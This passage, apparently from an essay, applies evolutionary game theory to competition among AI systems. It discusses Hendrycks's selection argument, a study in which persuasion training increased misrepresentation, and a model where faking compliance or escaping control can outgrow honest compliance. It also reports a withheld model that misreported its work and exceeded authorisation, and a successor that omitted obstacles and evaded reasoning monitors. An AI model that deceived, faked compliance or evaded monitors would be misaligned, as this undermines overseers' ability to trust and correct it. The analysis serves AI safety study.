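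An owner who wants only profit can use the same effect by hiring a manager who wants something else. In the duopoly, an owner could pay the manager according to sales as well as profit. Heifetz and colleagues note that this idea is standard in the literature on delegation. A manager who seems misaligned may therefore increase the owner's profit, as long as rivals know about the contract and the owner can't secretly change it.

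### When rivals cannot see the bias

The advantage disappears if the rival does not know about the bias. The rival then keeps producing 4, as it would against a profit-maximiser. A firm with a hidden bias of 3 produces 5.5 and earns 13.75, whereas a profit-maximiser would earn 16.

Its rival earns even less, 10. If survival depended on out-earning a single direct rival, the hidden bias would still win. But in a large population of randomly matched firms, nearly all the profit-maximisers meet one another and earn 16, so the biased type becomes rarer. Removing the bias therefore requires random matching as well as secrecy.

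Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied these conditions in a general model where evolution can produce any preferences. When players meet at random and can't observe each other's preferences, a stable population must behave like one in which everyone maximises actual payoffs. Some individuals may still have other goals, as long as these lead to the same behaviour.

In between, the bias shrinks gradually. Heifetz and colleagues give a formula for pairs that can observe each other's biases only some of the time. For this duopoly, the formula gives the following results.

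| Share of meetings in which firms see each other's bias | Bias that survives | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.40 | 11.52 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 13.96 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 15.63 |
| 0% | 0 | 16.00 |

Firms may also learn to respond to a bias without seeing it. Suppose the two firms meet repeatedly, and each chooses the output it prefers given what the other produced last time. The biased firm produces 5.5, the rival replies with 3.25, the biased firm increases to about 5.9, and they soon reach 6 and 3. Heifetz and colleagues point out that simple adjustment like this can replace knowledge of the other side's goals, provided it happens faster than selection.

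A firm might try to get the benefit of a bias at lower cost by pretending to have one. If pretending costs nothing, rivals will ignore it. An earlier version of *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) models the case where the cost of pretending rises with the square of the exaggeration. If exaggerating by one unit costs 1, the paper's formula gives a true bias of about 1.96 in this duopoly and an apparent bias of about 2.45. Selection therefore leaves firms that are biased and appear more biased than they are.

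Dekel and colleagues find that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable population must be efficient, meaning that its members do as well as they could by all behaving alike. In the duopoly, each firm would then produce 3 and earn 18. The earlier duopoly result differs because Heifetz and colleagues allow only one kind of bias, which can vary in size.

If any preference is possible, a new type could appear that produces 3 when it meets its own kind and otherwise behaves like the existing firms. It would earn 11.52 against them, the same as they earn against each other, and 18 against its own kind, so it would spread. This requires firms to recognise one another's goals reliably and to have goals that depend on whom they meet.

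### Meeting one's own kind

Secrecy does not restore profit-maximisation if similar firms meet more often than chance would bring them together. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) studied this case, which biologists and economists call assortative matching. Suppose that preferences are hidden, and that a rare new type meets its own kind with probability a and an ordinary firm otherwise. If ordinary firms produce y, a new type that produces x earns on average

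(1 − a)(12 − x − y)x + a(12 − 2x)x

If the existing firms all produce 12/(3 + a), no new type can do better than them. With random matching, a is zero and each firm produces 4, as profit-maximisers do. If a is one half, as it is for a rare inherited trait among siblings who interact, each firm produces about 3.43 and earns about 17.6.

Alger and Weibull show that selection in such cases favours individuals who give a weight of 1 − a to their own payoff and a weight of a to the payoff they would get if the other player did the same thing. They call such an individual *Homo moralis* because it partly considers what would happen if everyone acted alike. When a is zero, this preference is ordinary self-interest.

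The behaviour is moral only towards the other firm, since it raises the price customers pay. When a is one half, the price is about 5.14 per unit instead of 4. When a is 1, firms meet only their own kind, each firm produces 3, and the price is 6, as under a perfect cartel.

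## Competition among AI systems and their developers

Companies now compete through their AI systems as well as through prices and products. Revenue from a system that wins customers funds more copies of it and a successor built in much the same way, while a system that nobody pays for disappears. If the market selection hypothesis holds here, the AI systems that survive competition will serve profit, but they might still harm the people who use them or live alongside them.

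### Selfish machines or domestic animals

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition among AI systems and their developers is likely to cause harm. He argues that natural selection applies to AI systems because they vary, pass on their traits and differ in success. He expects it to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they have selfish feelings or intentions. He also expects companies and armies to hand over more decisions to AI, because those that wait for a person to approve every step will fall behind. In his view, systems that deceive or gather power will often get more done, so their developers will keep them.

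Animals sometimes help relatives, which carry the same genes, and others that return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people, because AI systems will resemble each other far more than they resemble us, and we may have little to offer a system much more capable than we are.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The selfish machine?* that AI development looks more like domestication. The evolution of dogs from wolves also met Hendrycks's conditions, but people chose which animals bred, often favouring docile ones. Even ruthless competition between breeders doesn't produce ruthless dogs, and companies can likewise compete fiercely to sell obedient software, since few customers want an assistant that ignores them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous, but only if they went feral, reproducing without human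 supervision.

In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry (who helped devise the compartment model of early cells) examined the question in terms of "evolvable AI", meaning AI that can evolve by natural selection. Boudry published a response the same year. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites Müller and colleagues on how far AI already evolves this way. Families of models multiply when companies deploy them or train new models on their output, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. The domestication argument is compatible with all of this, because domestic animals also multiply, vary and compete. The argument depends on how far people still choose the parents, and what they choose them for.

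I think the domestication reply is right about disobedience, but it is weaker than it seems on harm. Breeders get the traits they select for, and those traits can be bad for everyone else, including the animal. Flat-faced dogs struggle to breathe because buyers liked the look. Similarly, an AI sales assistant that lies to shoppers on its owner's behalf is obedient but still harmful.

### Models trained to win customers

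*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when language models are optimised for persuasion. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people, who commented on both messages and each picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the message the majority picked. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the comments.

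The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged to misrepresent the product or contain disinformation. The figures in brackets are the trained model's advantage over the untrained one in direct competition, in percentage points above an even split.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on winning messages and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
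| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.08) | 1.27% (+0.52) |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.26) | 2.60% (+5.93) |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.41) | 7.23% (+3.04) |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.16) | 6.41% (+4.87) |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.44) | 4.79% (+7.51) |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.82) | 5.53% (+2.43) |

Every trained model did at least slightly better with its audience, and in five of six cases it also misled people more often. In one pitch, a model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the number of deaths from "at least 78" to 80.

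The headline percentages make the increases sound larger than they were in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, from about 23 pitches to 27. El and Zou's abstract pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures similarly combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

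Two results don't fit the idea that lying wins customers. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often, but its sales barely rose. Llama's posts won more engagement even though their disinformation fell by 15% with one training method and 29% with the other. Perhaps Llama, which began with the highest rate of disinformation, had been inventing details that readers didn't like.

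El and Zou also ran their experiments with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average, and so did populist language in campaign statements, by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three of the four cases. They repeated the judging three times but report no repeats of the training, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

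Training did make Llama more persuasive, at least for sales. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches by the trained and untrained models, people preferred the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925. But lies couldn't backfire in the experiment. The simulated audience compared two messages without the facts behind them, and nobody bought a product and found that it didn't match the pitch. El and Zou note that real users have other sources of knowledge and can penalise a fabrication. Their results are decent evidence that selecting for persuasion can produce deception when customers can't check claims, but they don't show that it usually will when customers can.

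### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao ask when competition would favour AI systems that give up some of their own resources to help people. In their model, an AI lineage is a family of copies that inherit the same policy, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. A copy can use all its resources to produce more copies, which they call self-directed behaviour, or give up a fraction c of those resources to do something useful for people, which they call aligned behaviour. The policy sets the share f of copies that take the aligned action.

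Each generation has a probability p of a shock that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in the weights that all its copies use. Recovery then depends partly on people repairing and redeploying the copies. People recognise which copies helped them with accuracy s, so they restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The difference between the two is

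r = 2s − 1

A copy that people restore leaves h_H successors, and the lineage can produce h_A successors per copy without human help. People may also reward copies in normal times, increasing the number of successors each produces by a fraction B.

Lo and Zhao's main theorem gives the aligned share with the fastest long-run growth. If people can't tell the difference (s = ½), the share is zero. If people do better than chance and rB is at least c, it is 100%, because the rewards cover the cost of helping. Otherwise it is

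f* = p[1 + (1 − s)B]/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance against a shock. The second subtracts for help that reaches self-directed copies by mistake, and the third for the lineage's ability to recover alone.

Suppose a shock occurs in 2% of generations, helping causes a 5% loss, and there are no rewards. With perfect recognition and no self-repair, only the first term remains, which is 0.02/0.05, or 40%. The best policy is a mixture. The table shows how lineages with different policies do over 50 generations with one shock, compared with a lineage that has no losses and recovers fully.

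| Aligned share | Left after 49 normal generations | Recovers from the shock | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 10% | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 40% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.08 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the shock destroys it. One that always helps recovers fully, but by then helping has set it back 5% a generation for 49 generations.

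If people recognise helpful copies only 90% of the time, r is 0.8, and the best share becomes

0.40 − 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.2775

or about 28%. If lineages can also restore themselves at a fifth of human capacity, it becomes

0.2775 − 0.98 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0325

or about 3%. With no self-repair, selection favours no helping at all once people's accuracy is below about 78%. With 90% accuracy, helping disappears once lineages can restore themselves at about 23% of human capacity.

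Small rewards in normal times would do much more to make selection favour helping than repairs after a disaster would. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 6.25% of a copy's normal output raises rB to 0.05, and selection then favours helping every time.

### Why shared benefits are not enough

Depending on people is not enough to make AI systems help them, because all AI systems depend on people, including those that don't help. Samuel Butler suggested otherwise in 1863, in a passage that Lo and Zhao quote, where he wrote that machines will treat us kindly because they depend on us.

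Suppose one lineage of AI systems spends 5% of its resources on public health, and healthier people then provide 10% more computing power for all AI systems. The helpful lineage grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045, in each generation, which is faster than if nobody had helped. But a lineage that did nothing grows by a factor of 1.1. If the two start at equal size, the helpful lineage is less than 8% of the other's size after 50 generations. In the Price equation, selection depends only on differences in success between variants, so a benefit that reaches all of them equally has no effect. Selection favours helping only if people direct their support to the systems that helped.

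That takes effort, which creates the same problem among people. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people check carefully which AI systems deserve support and others don't bother. If everyone benefits equally from better AI, the careful people do extra work for no extra benefit, so they become rarer until nobody checks. If careful people get some additional benefit, checking can survive, but there may need to be enough of them at the start. Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited human trait, which is a questionable assumption, but companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to pay for an audit whose results help all their competitors.

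Lineages may also stop needing people if they can invest in repairing themselves instead of helping people in exchange for repairs. At 90% accuracy, each unit of resources spent on helping returns 0.8/0.05, or 16, units of human restoration for every unit of h_H. While self-repair returns less than this, the best share of resources to spend on helping stays at 28%. As soon as self-repair returns more, that share drops straight to zero.

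Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology, if people can repair only a limited number. Suppose a lineage's capacity to restore itself is a tenth of the human capacity available to each copy. The best share for it to spend on helping people is then about 16%. If the AI population doubles, people can do half as much for each copy, and the best share falls to 3%. If the population then grows another 14%, the best share falls to zero.

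Even a share of aligned activity well above zero may be too low to sustain the human population. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity helps that population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence can grow without limit, at least half of all activity must be aligned for the human population to survive. If less than half is aligned, and AI can outgrow the human population without human help, the human population eventually declines to nothing. AI that can't recover from shocks without people cannot outgrow them this way, because fewer people would mean fewer repairs, and the next shocks would reduce the AI population too.

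### How much to trust the model

The percentages above depend heavily on an assumption that copies of the same lineage act independently. Copies of a real model share weights and often do the same thing in the same situation. If they all act alike, a mixture no longer provides insurance, and the best policy is to help always or never. Helping beats not helping, with no self-repair and no rewards, if

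p × ln[s/(1 − s)] + (1 − p) × ln(1 − c) > 0

With a 2% chance of a shock and a 5% cost, this holds when people's accuracy is above about 92.5%. The best share is therefore zero at 90% accuracy, instead of 28%, and 100% at 95% accuracy. Getting better at recognising helpful systems matters in both versions, but in this one a small improvement can move the best share from zero to 100%.

Selection might also take too long to matter. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, populations took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to approach the best share. At 50 AI generations for each human one, that is about 12 to 45 human generations. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody has good estimates of the chance of a shock or the cost of helping. Neither their model nor Harris's model of programs that design their successors includes systems that understand the selection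 acting on them and respond deliberately.

### Whether good values are a handicap

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom raises the broader worry that competition among artificial minds could eliminate music, humour, friendship and play. These activities may once have helped our ancestors to reproduce, for example by showing that they were healthy and clever enough to spare the time and effort. In a future economy, artificial minds might have more efficient ways to prove their abilities, and those that did nothing but work could outcompete those that also enjoyed themselves. Bostrom considers a future with advanced technology and nobody conscious to benefit from it. He concludes that avoiding such an outcome might require a single authority able to control evolution.

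As with the helpful lineage, a small disadvantage compounds. If enjoying life takes 5% of a mind's resources each generation, a lineage of minds that enjoy life will be less than 8% of the size of a joyless lineage after 50 generations, assuming they started at the same size.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a reason to doubt this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). People with equally good AI could copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence, and decide later how to use that influence. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99% in 99 equal groups. If each group copies the AI's strategy, each should end up with as much as the AI, so people keep about 99%.

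On this view, an AI system that values music is at no competitive disadvantage if it can wait to act on that value. It can save and invest everything for 50 generations without falling behind, then spend the proceeds on music. Blume and Easley's results on complete markets also support this view, because a trader who wants to fund orchestras does as well as one who wants only to own more, provided they are equally patient and well informed.

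Christiano calls this an assumption and lists many ways it could fail. The most obvious is that people may not have equally good AI of their own. If nobody knows how to make the most capable systems pursue human goals, the winning strategy is to use systems that don't pursue them, and people can't copy that strategy without giving up those goals. Some strategies are also unavailable to anyone who cares about the consequences, such as threatening to poison the air and food, which an AI that needs neither can do.

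Postponing a goal exposes it to copying errors. While an AI system that loves music behaves exactly like a rival that wants only growth, selection does nothing to preserve the love of music. If one copy in a thousand loses it each generation, only about 37% of copies still have it after 1,000 generations. Competition won't prevent this loss, but people might, by copying the systems very accurately or checking for the goal.

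Christiano's argument seems to me good enough to reject the general claim that competition removes whatever isn't useful for competing. Bostrom's worry still applies to values that can't be postponed. People have to keep eating and breathing throughout the 50 generations, and nobody can make up for a century of careless testing by testing twice as much in the next. Most of what we would want from an aligned AI system, including honesty with its users, can't be postponed either. To survive competition, these qualities have to help the system compete every year, or somebody has to insist on them.

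### Release decisions as filters

At present, developers can refuse to release a model that appears self-directed. Lo and Zhao model this kind of control as a penalty. People judge whether each AI system is self-directed, with a 10% chance of error, and the systems they judge self-directed lose some fraction of their successors. Complying reduces a system's growth by 10%. A system can instead look compliant without being so, which reduces its growth by 15%, or spread by routes that people don't control, which reduces it by 20%. This table shows the growth of each type relative to a self-directed system that nobody penalises, which has a growth of 1.

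| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretends to comply | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty isn't worth avoiding. Under a stronger one, pretending to comply works better, because compliant systems are sometimes penalised by mistake and successful pretenders never are. The upper limit disappears if people judge more accurately. If they made errors only 1% of the time, compliant systems would grow by 0.892 even under a 90% penalty and would beat all the others.

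The controls also have to stay in place. If they end and people support AI systems indiscriminately, compliance becomes purely a disadvantage again. Lo and Zhao calculate that, with a disadvantage of 5% per AI generation and 50 AI generations to a human one, fully aligned systems would fall to about 8% of their former size relative to self-directed ones within one human generation.

Refusing to release a model is the harshest penalty a developer normally uses, and OpenAI used it on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model was due in October as the successor to OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and was designed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended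 to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had missed the company's standard on both counts.

This is much like domestication as Boudry and Friederich describe it, with OpenAI as the breeder who examines an animal, dislikes its temperament and doesn't breed from it. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a fairly good standard, at least by the company's own account. OpenAI had reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another of its models. The next version was worse in some respects, and OpenAI's screening detected this.

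Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, on 17 November, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list its shares. OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and cut off their internet access before resuming. The company said the new model beat Anthropic's best on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

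The evidence on whether the new model is better behaved is mixed. According to OpenAI's safety document for the release, quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The fault may well be much milder in the new model, but OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so the results don't show how much of the problem the extra two months removed.

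OpenAI therefore did act as a filter when delay was expensive, which counts against any simple version of Hendrycks's argument. But it also released a model with a known fault in reporting its own work. Jain acknowledged that safety involves a trade-off. A company that held back every model with such a fault might have nothing to sell, and its customers would go to competitors with lower standards.

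Developers don't filter every use equally. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on their election task through OpenAI's service, the company's checks rejected the job. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media, although misleading messages had increased in those tasks too.

A filter also works only as well as its tests. OpenAI reports in the same document that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi concludes that similar scores on alignment tests may therefore hide a decline. Recognising a test makes cheating on it easier, though it isn't itself cheating. In Lo and Zhao's example, making cheating slightly easier is enough to make it the better strategy, whatever the penalty.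 If looking compliant lowered pretenders' growth by 9% instead of 15%, they would grow by 0.91 and compliant systems by at most 0.90.
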